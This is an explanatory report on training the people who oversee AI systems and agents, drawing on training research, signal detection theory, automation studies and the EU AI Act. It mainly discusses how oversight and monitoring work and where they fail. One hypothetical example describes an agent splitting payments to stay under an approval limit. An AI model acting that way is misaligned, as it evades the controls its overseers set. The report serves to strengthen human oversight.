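# Training the people who oversee AI systems: applying Salas' four-area training framework

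## The four-area framework and the overseer's job

An overseer of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a person who monitors the system while an organisation uses it and steps in when something goes wrong. Some overseers check single results, such as a program's reading of a brain scan. Others supervise AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps by taking actions such as editing files or sending payments. Laws including the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of some systems, and the organisations that use those systems must decide how to prepare their overseers.

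Psychologists have studied workplace training for decades, and much of what they found should apply to overseeing AI systems. This is uncertain, though, because much of the research concerns skills that people use every working day, such as selling or serving customers. An overseer of a reliable system may rarely meet a serious failure, and so may hardly ever use the most important skill, which is recognising such a failure and acting on it.

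In *The Science of Training*, Salas and Cannon-Bowers (2001) sorted the training research of the 1990s into four areas, which follow a programme from planning to what happens after the training ends. Eduardo Salas was then a psychologist at the University of Central Florida, and Janis Cannon-Bowers worked for the US Navy's Naval Air Warfare Center Training Systems Division. Their examples lean towards cockpits, simulators and military teams, but also include shops and restaurants.

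### The 2001 review

The review covers research from 1992 to January 2000. By its own account it is selective and descriptive, and it mostly reports the findings of individual studies without pooling them into common estimates. One of its five areas is theory, where it lists new models and concepts and concludes that training research no longer deserves its reputation for lacking theory. The other four are practical: needs analysis, antecedent conditions, training methods and post-training conditions.

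A needs analysis means finding out, before anyone designs a course, what it must teach, to whom, and in what organisation. The organisational part compares the aims of the training with the employer's goals, resources and constraints, and with the support people will get for using what they learned. This step should catch conflicts, such as a company training reviewers to check carefully and then paying them by the number of items they clear. Task analysis describes what people do, under which conditions, and what knowledge, skills and attitudes they need.

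For jobs that consist mostly of judgment, a list of visible duties is not enough. Cognitive task analysis is a set of procedures for drawing out the cues, judgments and knowledge that skilled people use, for instance by having experts talk aloud as they work. Trainers can use the results with little change, building simulated scenarios and feedback from the cues that experts notice. Person analysis, the remaining part, identifies who needs the training and what each person lacks.

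Salas and Cannon-Bowers were rather blunt about needs analysis in a review that otherwise celebrates a decade of progress. They wrote that most training researchers consider it the most important phase, yet it "remains largely an art rather than a science". They found little empirical work on it, and none on person analysis. The closest work was the literature on 360-degree feedback, in which a worker's superiors, peers and subordinates all give ratings.

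That gap matters for oversight because an easy way for employers to choose overseers is to pick the people who already use AI a lot. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) gives some reason to distrust this shortcut. In that study, 36 people each supervised AI agents through six tasks: two with a blatant defect, two with a silent one and two with none. People's reported experience with agent tools had no detectable relation to whether they resolved the defects. A sample of 36 could easily miss a moderate effect, so experience may still help, but the study gives employers no grounds for treating heavy users as ready-made overseers.

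Antecedent conditions are whatever is in place before training starts, including what trainees bring with them. Cognitive ability helps people learn, but according to the review it predicts success in training and not necessarily success on the job. Self-efficacy, the belief that one can perform a specific task, went with better learning and performance so consistently that the review suggested designing training to raise it. Trainees also differ in goal orientation. People with a mastery orientation want to become competent at something new, while people with a performance orientation want good evaluations and try to avoid bad ones. An overseer with a performance orientation might well dislike raising an alarm that could turn out to be false, though that is a guess and not a finding from the review.

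Motivation is the direction, effort, intensity and persistence that people bring to learning, and it depends on both the person and the situation. Part of that situation is the pre-training environment, which includes how the employer presents the course and what trainees remember of earlier ones. Quinones (1995) found that describing the same training as advanced or as remedial changed trainees' motivation and how much they learned. Bad experiences with previous training also affected learning and retention. If these results carry over to oversight training, an employer who presents it as a legal formality probably does some harm to trainees' motivation before the first session.

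On training methods, the review reduces effective instruction to four elements: trainees get the relevant information, see the skill demonstrated, practise it, and receive feedback during and after practice. An overseer could get an explanation of how an agent tends to fail, watch a recording of an experienced reviewer catching such a failure, and then review a set of cases containing planted errors. Afterwards, the overseer would learn which errors they missed and what signs pointed to them.

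Schmidt and Bjork argued in 1992 that varying the tasks and giving feedback less often makes people perform worse during training but improves how much they retain and how widely they can apply it. If they are right, a high score at the end of a course is weak evidence of later performance. Baldwin found a similar pattern for demonstrations in a 1992 study of assertiveness training. Trainees who saw only good examples were best at reproducing the behaviour in a setting like the training one, but those who saw both good and bad examples were best at using it elsewhere four weeks later. The finding about use elsewhere is more relevant to overseers, because they have to cope with failures that no instructor thought to include.

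The evidence on simulation is mixed. Israeli Air Force flight school cadets who spent ten hours on a complex computer game did much better in later test flights than a matched group who had not played it. Its designers based the game on an analysis of the skills that flying demands, and it did not need to look like a cockpit. But Salas and Cannon-Bowers complained that nobody knew precisely why simulators work, and that most evaluations had asked trainees for their reactions without measuring learning or performance.

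Post-training conditions cover evaluation and transfer. The results of an evaluation depend on what it measures. One meta-analysis in the review found that trainees' ratings of how useful a course was predicted later use of the skill better than their enjoyment of the course did, or even measures of what they had learned. Such ratings are cheap for employers to collect, but they may not help much with overseers. An overseer who has yet to see a real failure can only guess whether a course was useful, whereas a salesperson can judge within a week.

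Transfer is the extent to which people apply, generalise and maintain on the job what they learned in training, a definition the review takes from Baldwin and Ford (1988). A person can do one of these and fail at the others. Someone trained to spot an agent paying a forged invoice applies the skill by stopping such a payment at work, generalises it by recognising an unfamiliar kind of fraud, and maintains it by still being able to do either a year later.

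According to the studies in the review, several conditions affect transfer. Trained people need an opportunity to perform, meaning a chance to use the skill at work. Long delays between training and use lead to skill decay, the loss of an unused skill. Support from supervisors and peers helps, as does a good transfer climate, meaning the cues, rewards and help at work that encourage people to use what they learned. The review's two field studies on climate, in a fast food chain and a supermarket chain, both found that it mattered a good deal. But restaurant and supermarket staff presumably had a chance to use their training on the next shift. An overseer may have supportive managers and a sensible reward scheme and still lack the opportunity to use the training.

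The authors had reservations about this area too. Most studies measured transfer by survey, and few had deliberately changed the climate to see what happened. Evaluations of training that failed were missing from the literature, though the authors suspected many existed. They wrote that "we just do not know" whether employers were acting on any of this research.

### Before, during and after

Eleven years later Salas returned to the subject with Scott Tannenbaum, Kurt Kraiger and Kimberly Smith-Jentsch. *The Science of Training and Development in Organizations* (2012) is written for executives and policymakers as well as researchers, and is arranged by time. Before training, an employer should analyse needs and create a suitable climate for learning. During training, it should build the right mindset in trainees and follow sound principles of instruction. Afterwards, it should make sure trainees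 apply what they learned on the job, and evaluate the programme. By 2018 Salas had moved to Rice University, whose *Building better workers* (2018) describes a checklist of yes-or-no questions with the same three divisions.

The 2012 version keeps most of the 2001 content but moves some of it. Self-efficacy, goal orientation and motivation were antecedent conditions in 2001, but a summary by the Association for Talent Development (ATD), a trade body for corporate trainers, shows them under "during" in 2012. This makes them things for an instructor to influence, not merely traits that people arrive with. The four elements of instruction remain, and ATD's *Science of Learning 101* (2015) adds from the 2012 review that good training also includes remediation, so that people who have not yet learned the material can try again.

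Two points in the later review apply directly to overseers. The first is that people should be trained close to the time they will use a skill, and need further practice to stay proficient if they will use it only infrequently. According to ATD, most organisations do not provide that practice unless they have to. The second is that training may be the wrong remedy. Industry Week's *The 'Before' of Training* quotes the 2012 authors as saying that training "is not always the ideal solution to address performance deficiencies", and that a good needs analysis can reveal when something else would work better. This possibility deserves serious consideration with overseers, because a lot can go wrong in the job for reasons unrelated to their skill.

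### What an overseer does

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most useful description of the job for this purpose. The paper grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor what the system does and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if harm becomes less likely and less severe. "Deliberate" means in practice that an organisation has to assign people to the role, train them for it and give them a place in its structure.

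Monitoring means continually comparing the system's behaviour with some standard, such as a performance threshold or a professional norm. The overseer then has to judge how serious a risk is and decide whether and how to intervene. Intervening can mean correcting an output, halting a process, passing a case to somebody else or sending the system back for redesign.

How demanding the overseer's job is depends on what the organisation expects. In a handover, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, and needs to understand the situation well enough to do so safely. Error detection requires the person to notice that an output is wrong without being told. The most ambitious aim, which Gaube and colleagues call synergy, is for the human and the system together to do better than either would alone. That requires leaving correct outputs alone as well as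 catching wrong ones. An overseer who overrides everything would do harm at work, even though they would score well on a naive test of error detection.

The paper also sets out the conditions for successful monitoring and intervention. The right information must be available, and the overseer must detect the relevant cues in it and interpret them correctly. The overseer must then be able to act, which takes skill, authority and willingness, and a workable intervention must exist. Training can improve detection, interpretation and skill, but it cannot supply a missing log entry or give a junior reviewer permission to shut down a system that earns money. An organisational analysis should find such obstacles before anyone arranges training. Theories of attention and automation address why monitoring is hard to train for even when all these conditions are met.

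Gaube and colleagues distinguish at least three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person watches the task and can halt, change or override single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on a patient. Systemic oversight covers many cases and leads to changes in the system or in how people use it. A designer might notice that accuracy has been slipping for weeks and retrain the model. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining based on patient reports. Information passes between the layers, and one person can hold more than one role. A radiologist may use the AI tool to make a diagnosis, overrule it on that diagnosis, and report a pattern of mistakes to the people who maintain it.

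The framework has not yet been tested. Small teams of the co-authors filled in a template based on it for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. The exercise helped them identify problems. In the hiring case, for example, writing down the duties of the two designated overseers revealed a risk that neither would feel responsible. But this does not show that organising oversight this way reduces harm. The authors also concede that real-time oversight, their main concern, may be infeasible for systems in which many AI agents interact.

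### Three overseers

The word "overseer" covers jobs that differ enough to need different training. One example is a clerk in an accounts department that uses an AI agent to process invoices. The agent reads an invoice, matches it to an order, prepares a payment and then waits for the clerk to approve, change or refuse it. In this simple form of real-time oversight, the clerk makes many small decisions. Most are presumably easy, but occasionally the clerk makes one that the company cannot undo.

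Someone has to judge the agent's actions while it is running, because even thorough testing and a check of its results at the end of the day can miss errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions they might take, and that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch their errors. Some of those errors are also costly or irreversible. For training, this suggests practising on actions in mid-task, with the time pressure and partial information that the clerk will have on the job.

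Each morning, a colleague of the clerk reads the records of agent sessions that monitoring software flagged as suspicious the previous day and decides which alarms are real. She has more time than the clerk but less power, because the agent has already acted. She can reverse some actions, suspend the agent, or report that the same odd behaviour has appeared in nine sessions. That last task is part of systemic oversight, and it requires skill at spotting patterns across cases, which approving single payments would not develop.

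Such records are hard to read accurately. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked the work of an agent that operates a computer. Participants using the usual verbose display of the agent's steps missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. A redesigned display, which stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. This complicates the advice to raise trainees' self-efficacy, because confidence and competence seem to rise together in ordinary training but did not here.

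The remaining example is a domain expert who checks outputs in their own field. Gaube and colleagues describe a hiring manager whose company uses software to score recorded job interviews from 0 to 100 for an applicant's fit. The software first transcribes what the applicant says. Poor audio causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. The manager can see a warning about audio quality and transcription errors, and can set the score aside and assess the applicant independently. The manager already knows how to judge applicants, but has to learn where this particular system goes wrong and that a plausible-looking low score may be the result of poor audio.

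Experts may not adapt well to overseeing AI. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that oversight can turn people who used to rely on their own judgment into monitors of a machine, in work that may be monotonous, stressful or remote from their expertise. Participants in its design workshops often tried to check every item individually, which they found ineffective and frustrating. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study with tutors, treats badly designed oversight work as one way oversight can fail. Overseers may start to rubber-stamp decisions, or feel useless because an accurate system leaves them little to contribute. A course in spotting errors would do little to help with these problems, but changing the job might help more.

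### Whether anyone has tested the framework on overseers

No published study appears to have applied all four areas to people who oversee AI systems and then measured how well they did the job. Existing work covers parts of the framework, and much of it comes from transport.

Research on training overseers has come furthest in automated driving. In *A new approach for Training Needs Analysis*, Merriman, Plant and colleagues (2023) broke the task of driving an automated vehicle into steps and used them to identify what drivers need to learn. A companion study, *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters* (2023), evaluated a training package in a driving simulator. Together, the studies cover needs analysis, training methods and evaluation, but a simulator session cannot show whether drivers still have the skill after months on the road.

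Remote operation of vehicles is a closer match in some ways, because the operator sits in a control room and the machine does most of the work. *Analyzing the remote operation task* describes it as a new profession whose requirements are not yet properly known, and proposes a form of task analysis to identify them. On the railways, Europe's Rail's *D38.1 Training guidelines operational guidelines and instructions training material* (2026) reports that trainees learned the basic skills of driving a train remotely quite quickly, but kept having trouble with staying aware of the situation around the train, estimating distances and braking to a target. Remote drivers control the train themselves, so this is not oversight in the strict sense. Still, overseers of AI agents may well learn the controls quickly too, and take far longer to learn to follow what is going on.

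Researchers have also studied how to teach people to work alongside AI. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, has a chapter on training human-AI teams that draws on Salas's research into team training. *Teaming Up With an AI Agent* (2026) investigated whether people can learn the necessary teamwork skills efficiently. Trainees in that study share a task with the agent, whereas an overseer has to judge the agent's work and sometimes stop it.

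## Theory: why oversight is hard to train for

People who oversee reliable AI systems rarely use their most important skill. Psychologists explained why this is a problem decades before anyone supervised an AI agent.

### How automation removes practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, noticed that engineers often automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks are usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. She argued that automation leaves people badly prepared for both.

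Taking over requires skill at controlling the process, and that skill fades when people do not use it. When bringing a plant to a new setting, an operator who is out of practice overshoots and corrects, where a practised one needs only a few smooth actions. The unpractised operator then cannot easily tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from their own adjustments. Operators mostly take over when something has already gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual, and by then their skill has faded.

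Knowledge of how the process behaves has the same problem. People recall what they use often, and Bainbridge thought this kind of knowledge develops only through use and feedback. Operators who learn the theory in a classroom without practical exercises probably won't understand or remember much of it. She also reported a worry that automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. The same could happen in an accounts department, where a clerk who spent ten years matching invoices to orders knows what a strange invoice looks like, but a successor who has only approved an agent's matches may not.

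Bainbridge was even more pessimistic about monitoring than about taking over. She cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. This limit applies less directly to a clerk who must approve each payment, because the clerk has something to do, but Bainbridge's other objection does apply. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, and then ask a person to check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The person can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

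Forty years later, Mica Endsley, who studies situation awareness, argued in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that all of this applies to AI. Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it implies and what will probably happen next. Her "automation conundrum" states that as people automate more functions and the automation becomes more reliable, an overseer is less likely to have the critical information and be able to take over.

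Endsley added some difficulties specific to AI. Systems based on machine learning have no readable rules, so people have to learn from experience how a system behaves, and then the system may change. People are also bad at noticing when they have lost track. Her meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between how aware people thought they were and their measured awareness. An overseer who has stopped following an agent's work may therefore see no reason to slow down and look harder. Endsley's claim that AI is "still not that intelligent" described the systems of 2023 and is now badly out of date, but the conundrum does not depend on it, because if she is right, better systems make the overseer's position worse.

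An employer could foresee all this and still let the skill decline. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that checks its work with both an automated checker and human skill, and pays to maintain the skill. The model's central condition is ∂²*m*/∂*K*∂*G* > 0, where *m* is the probability of missing an error while the checker works, *K* is human skill and *G* is the checker's precision. More skill still lowers *m*, but by less when the checker is more precise, so the organisation pays for less practice.

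In the paper's numerical illustration, the organisation with the best checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, against 86.8% for the one with the worst. But the organisation with the best checker has kept up no routine practice, so when the checker first fails, it detects 21.5% of errors, against 75.0% for the one with the worst checker. These percentages follow from inputs chosen for the illustration and are not estimates for any real workplace. The condition also does not always hold, because some tools make expert interpretation more valuable.

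### Hits, misses and false alarms

Oversight is hard to train for partly because skills fade and serious errors are rare. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) analyse error detection with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions based on uncertain evidence. Flagging a real error is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Flagging a correct action is a false alarm, and letting it through is a correct rejection.

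An overseer looks for signs of trouble, such as an unfamiliar supplier or a strange amount, and flags an action when the evidence passes some threshold. Errors produce stronger evidence on average, but some correct actions look odd and some errors look fine. Results therefore depend on both the overseer's sensitivity, which is how well they can tell errors from correct actions, and their response bias, which is how readily they report an error given the evidence. The threshold represents response bias and is separate from sensitivity. Teaching someone better cues should raise their sensitivity. Telling them to be more careful may only lower their threshold, so that they catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

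Langer and colleagues extend the analysis from inaccurate outputs to unfair ones. Somebody must first choose a standard of fairness, because overseers using different standards will disagree about which outputs are errors. Without a chosen standard, a trainer cannot tell whether a trainee's flag was a hit or a false alarm.

In the simplest version of the theory, sensitivity is *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate), where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A test made up entirely of faulty cases can't measure sensitivity because it gives no false-alarm rate, and someone who flagged every case would get full marks.

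Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions and 2 of them are serious errors. The overseer has an 80% hit rate and a 2% false-alarm rate (a *d′* of about 2.9), a performance that would be impressive in most jobs. On average, this overseer catches 1.6 of the errors and raises about 200 false alarms (2% of 9,998), so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. If each false alarm takes five minutes to clear, the overseer spends more than ten hours on false alarms for every error caught.

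The overseer could require stronger evidence before flagging anything. If sensitivity stays the same, lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% leaves only about 10 false alarms, but the hit rate falls to about 42%.

For comparison, *EduPanel* (2026) gives rates from real experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including errors that researchers had planted. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. The table applies these rates to the same 10,000 actions, though they may not hold for other work because judging teaching is more subjective than checking a payment.

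| Overseer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Real errors caught | False alarms | False alarms per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 80% | 2% | 1.6 | 200 | 125 |
| Same sensitivity, stricter threshold | 42% | 0.1% | 0.8 | 10 | 12 |
| Rates from *EduPanel* | 44% | 10% | 0.9 | 1,000 | about 1,100 |

About a quarter of the expert ratings in that study concerned planted errors, so the base rate (the share of cases in which the AI system makes an error that matters) was more than a thousand times higher than in the worked example. The experts had much more reason to expect errors than most overseers will.

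A low base rate also makes accuracy a poor measure of an overseer. Someone who approves all 10,000 actions without reading them is right 99.98% of the time, while the skilled overseer in the worked example is right about 98% of the time.

When errors are rare, letting doubtful cases through can be the sensible choice. Suppose that correct decisions do no harm and the overseer wants to minimize the total harm from mistakes. If *p* is the base rate of errors, they should flag an action only when the evidence is at least ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (harm from a false alarm/harm from a miss) times as likely to come from an error as from a correct action. At 2 errors in 10,000 actions, the first factor is 4,999. The overseer should therefore require very strong evidence unless a miss does thousands of times as much harm as a false alarm.

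Overseers can therefore miss errors without being lazy or badly trained. Gaube and colleagues point out that the perceived downsides of errors and interventions affect how overseers interpret what they see, and an employer can change those downsides. If a quick second opinion is available and nobody complains about false alarms, overseers can set a lower threshold for raising an alarm. In Gan and Gan's illustration, the organisation that had not kept up any practice raises its detection rate from 21.5% to 50.6% by accepting a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, without anyone becoming more skilled.

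### How often an overseer meets a serious error

The job provides little practice at catching serious errors. At the same base rate of 1 serious error in every 5,000 actions, an overseer who reviews 200 actions a day encounters one every 25 working days on average, or perhaps ten a year.

Serious errors come in different kinds, such as forged invoices, duplicate payments and payments to the wrong account. If there are ten equally common kinds, the overseer meets each one about once in 250 working days, or roughly once a year. If errors occur at random, the overseer has a 37% chance of meeting no example of a given kind in that time.

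Overseers also learn only from the errors they find out about. With an 80% hit rate, they catch a serious error about once every 31 working days, and they learn nothing from a miss unless somebody reports it later. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the same person raises about four false alarms a day, or 100 for every serious error that occurs, caught or missed, so they mostly learn that suspicious things turn out to be fine.

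### From training to an ordinary working day

The standard model of transfer comes from Baldwin and Ford's 1988 review. *Writing Knowledge Transfer* summarises the model as having three inputs: the trainee's characteristics, the design of the training and the work environment. All three affect what people learn and retain. The trainee's characteristics and the work environment can also affect transfer directly. The design affects transfer only through what people learn and retain, so a well-designed course cannot make up for a workplace that gives people no reason or chance to use what they learned.

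Grossman and Salas (2011) used the model in *The transfer of training* to identify the factors most consistently related to transfer. The trainee factors include ability, self-efficacy, motivation and how useful trainees think the training is. The training design factors are demonstrations of the behaviour, realistic settings and error management, which means teaching people to expect mistakes and learn from them. The work environment factors include transfer climate, support, follow-up and the opportunity to perform. A reliable AI system takes away much of that opportunity.

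Baldwin and Ford counted both maintenance and generalisation as parts of transfer. Maintenance is hard for overseers because they may go a year without seeing a forged invoice, and their skill at spotting one decays in that time. Researchers have measured the rate of this kind of decay for other tasks.

Generalisation is harder for overseers too. Researchers distinguish near transfer, which is using a skill in situations much like those in training, from far transfer, which is using it in situations that differ considerably. An overseer whose course covered only forgeries shows near transfer by catching a forged invoice that resembles a training example, and far transfer by noticing that an agent has started splitting payments to stay under an approval limit. Overseers will need a good deal of far transfer if agents keep failing in new ways.

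A course can also succeed on both counts while an employer learns little about how people will work on an ordinary day. Psychologists distinguish maximum performance, which is what people can do when they know they are being tested, from typical performance, which is what they do the rest of the time. The two are only moderately related. In *Working Hard and Working Smart*, Klehe and Anderson had 138 people search for information on the internet under both conditions. Under the maximum condition, people more often chose to put in effort, tried harder and kept it up longer. When everyone is trying hard, differences in results reflect ability more than motivation.

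An internet search is a short task, and participants in an experiment probably never get as bored as an overseer who has been approving invoices for nearly a year. The gap between tested and ordinary performance could well be larger for overseers. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants, and researchers have studied it at length in laboratory experiments. It is a failure of typical performance, so an announced test with planted errors might not reveal it at all.

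### Predictions for the four areas

These theories predict that each of the four areas will work somewhat differently for oversight than for ordinary jobs. A needs analysis should record which skills the job requires and how often each is used. Salas and Cannon-Bowers wanted it to identify the cues that tell people when to apply a skill, but any one overseer may have seen too few serious errors to know those cues. Fifty overseers with the workload above would together meet each kind of error about once a week, so an analyst should collect cases from all of them instead of interviewing only the best one.

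Among the antecedent conditions, confidence should predict performance less well for overseers than for other trainees. Self-efficacy is associated with good performance in ordinary training, presumably in part because people find out when they are wrong. Overseers often do not find out, and Endsley's meta-analysis suggests that they cannot sense their errors either. Experience doing the underlying work by hand should be more valuable. If Bainbridge was right about later generations of operators, a course that works for former invoice clerks could fail with people hired straight into oversight. Endsley recommends teaching the task itself as well as how to work with the AI.

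Training should mix seeded failures (known errors) with many correct cases, and give feedback on false alarms as well as misses. The proportion of errors is hard to choose. If a fifth of the practice cases contain errors, trainees get plenty of practice at finding them, but they will probably learn a threshold for flagging errors that is far too low for the job, and abandon it after a few weeks of false alarms. Better sensitivity, the ability to tell errors from correct cases, should last longer at work than a lower threshold.

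Bainbridge also noted that simulators can't fully prepare operators, because nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She recommended teaching general strategies, and thought it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. For the invoice clerk, a general strategy might be to ask what evidence would show that a payment was wrong, then look for it.

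Post-training conditions should matter most, because the employer has to create the practice that the job does not supply. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly each shift, or giving them time on a simulator. She warned against making the real system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting test cases in live work could also reduce trust, though telling overseers that some cases are planted and revealing each one afterwards might help.

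Retraining people only after a failure would be too late. Gan and Gan calculate that if new training takes four periods to take effect and 10% of capability disappears each period, an organisation that needs a capability of at least 1 throughout has to start with 1.372. According to Endsley, people also need refresher training whenever the AI changes, even if they have forgotten nothing. Announced tests measure maximum performance, so an employer who wants to measure typical performance has to include some unannounced ones.

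### The argument that overseers do get practice

The worked examples count only serious errors, but many overseers get practice from correcting minor ones every day. If the same agent makes a minor mistake, such as a wrong cost code or a misspelt name, in 3% of its actions, an overseer who reviews 200 actions a day will have about six to fix. Fixing them uses many of the skills needed in a serious failure, including reading the agent's records, comparing them with the source documents and overriding the agent. Bainbridge accepted that operators who deal with frequent alarms get a lot of experience of controlling and thinking about the process. She wrote that operators of the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most training.

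The objection is convincing where small and serious errors have the same cause. An agent that misreads a decimal point may overpay by ten pounds one day and ten thousand the next, so an overseer who catches the small error is practising for the large one. The objection is much weaker for forged invoices, because every code and name may be correct, and spotting one after months of fixing cost codes would be far transfer.

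People can also do a lot of checking without checking the right thing. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* ran tests and inspected what the agents had produced, but when they missed a silent defect, they had never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed it. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. Daily work of this kind could strengthen a habit of checking that catches small errors but misses serious ones.

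Frequent decisions can also wear down attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop examining them closely. Hundreds of approvals a week then give them little practice at evaluating requests.

Even people who notice an error do not always act on it. The experts in *EduPanel* agreed much less with planted errors than with correct outputs, yet they changed their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with planted errors, compared with 17% of the cases where the AI was right. Overseers who correct small errors every day may be more likely to act, because they are used to overruling the system. This advantage may shrink as the agent improves, because it will make fewer small errors too.

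## What laws and official rules require of overseers

If a reliable AI system gives its overseers almost no practice at catching serious errors, their employers have to provide that practice, and the law could require them to. European and American rules describe fairly well what an overseer should be able to do. They also require some training, but they rarely require practice and almost never require evidence that the training worked.

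### The EU AI Act

The AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market, and deployers, the organisations that use it. Its main oversight duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public administration. These duties should therefore cover the manager who checks interview scores, but probably not the clerk who approves an agent's invoice payments, even though a bad payment could cost the company a lot. Employers can't avoid the duties by adding a human reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that, under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether a system counts as high-risk.

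Article 14 is mainly about providers. They must supply the system in a way that enables overseers to do five things, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page sets out in full. In short, overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect and address anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what the system produces
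- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state

This list is a decent start on a task analysis, and it is demanding. "Unexpected performance" includes failures that no instructor thought of, so the first item calls for far transfer. An overseer might go years without needing to do the last. But the provider only has to enable people to do these things, "as appropriate and proportionate", whether or not they ever do them. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and human oversight, makes the similar point that Article 14 requires a human to be able to override the system but doesn't require one to be present.

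The item on automation bias is odd because it concerns awareness, not behaviour. Someone can know that people trust AI too much and still do it themselves. The effect can be large. The same paper cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Article 14 doesn't define how much reliance is too much.

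Article 14 prescribes a specific checking procedure only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera to a database. Before a deployer acts on a match, at least two competent and trained people must verify it separately, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. If each checker would wrongly confirm 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. But if each confirms 90% of true matches, both will confirm only 81%, so more true matches are rejected. Much of the benefit disappears if the second checker can see the first one's answer, or if both trust the system for the same bad reason.

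Article 26 covers the employer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This requirement touches on three of the four areas, since it names training directly, competence is partly an antecedent condition, and authority and support affect what happens after training. Authority matters because, as Gaube and colleagues warn, badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control in which people have the responsibility to prevent harm but not the power.

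The Act does not define "necessary". An employer could argue that one course is enough, or a certificate held at hiring. But a person whose skill has decayed arguably no longer has the necessary competence. On that reading, employers would have to provide refresher training, although Article 26 does not say so explicitly.

Deployers must also report serious incidents, suspend a system they have reason to think presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The logs could provide good practice cases for training, provided somebody goes back and finds the errors that the overseers missed. At the error rate in the earlier worked example, six months of one overseer's logs would contain about five serious errors, and the logs of fifty overseers about 250.

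Article 4, on AI literacy, applies to AI systems generally, so it covers the invoice clerk too. It used to require providers and deployers to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty in July 2026. Organisations must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers justified the change by saying that the stricter duty didn't suit every organisation and was a burden, particularly for smaller companies.

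The new Article 4 still requires organisations to take into account what their staff already know and the context in which they will use the system, which is the closest these provisions come to a person analysis. But an employer can now comply without any member of staff reaching a particular standard.

### When the European duties apply

The Omnibus postponed Articles 14 and 26 without changing their wording. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that installed its interview-scoring software in 2026 might therefore never have to meet the training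 requirement in Article 26.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, contracts, if anything, will determine whether the human fallback is real. This seems slightly too strong, because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, regulators do not accept a token human review as a way around that restriction; the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data. Still, a company buying an AI system now would be sensible to put some oversight requirements in the contract, for example by requiring the provider to supply realistic examples of failures for training.

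### Two American examples

In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on how federal agencies should use AI. Its stricter rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must ensure that operators of these systems have enough training, assessment and oversight to interpret and act on the output and to manage the risks.

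The memorandum's term "assessment" goes a little further than the AI Act because it suggests checking operators as well as teaching them. But the memorandum doesn't set a test or a pass mark. The 2024 memorandum it replaced called for periodic training and named automation bias as a problem to combat, but let each agency decide how often to train.

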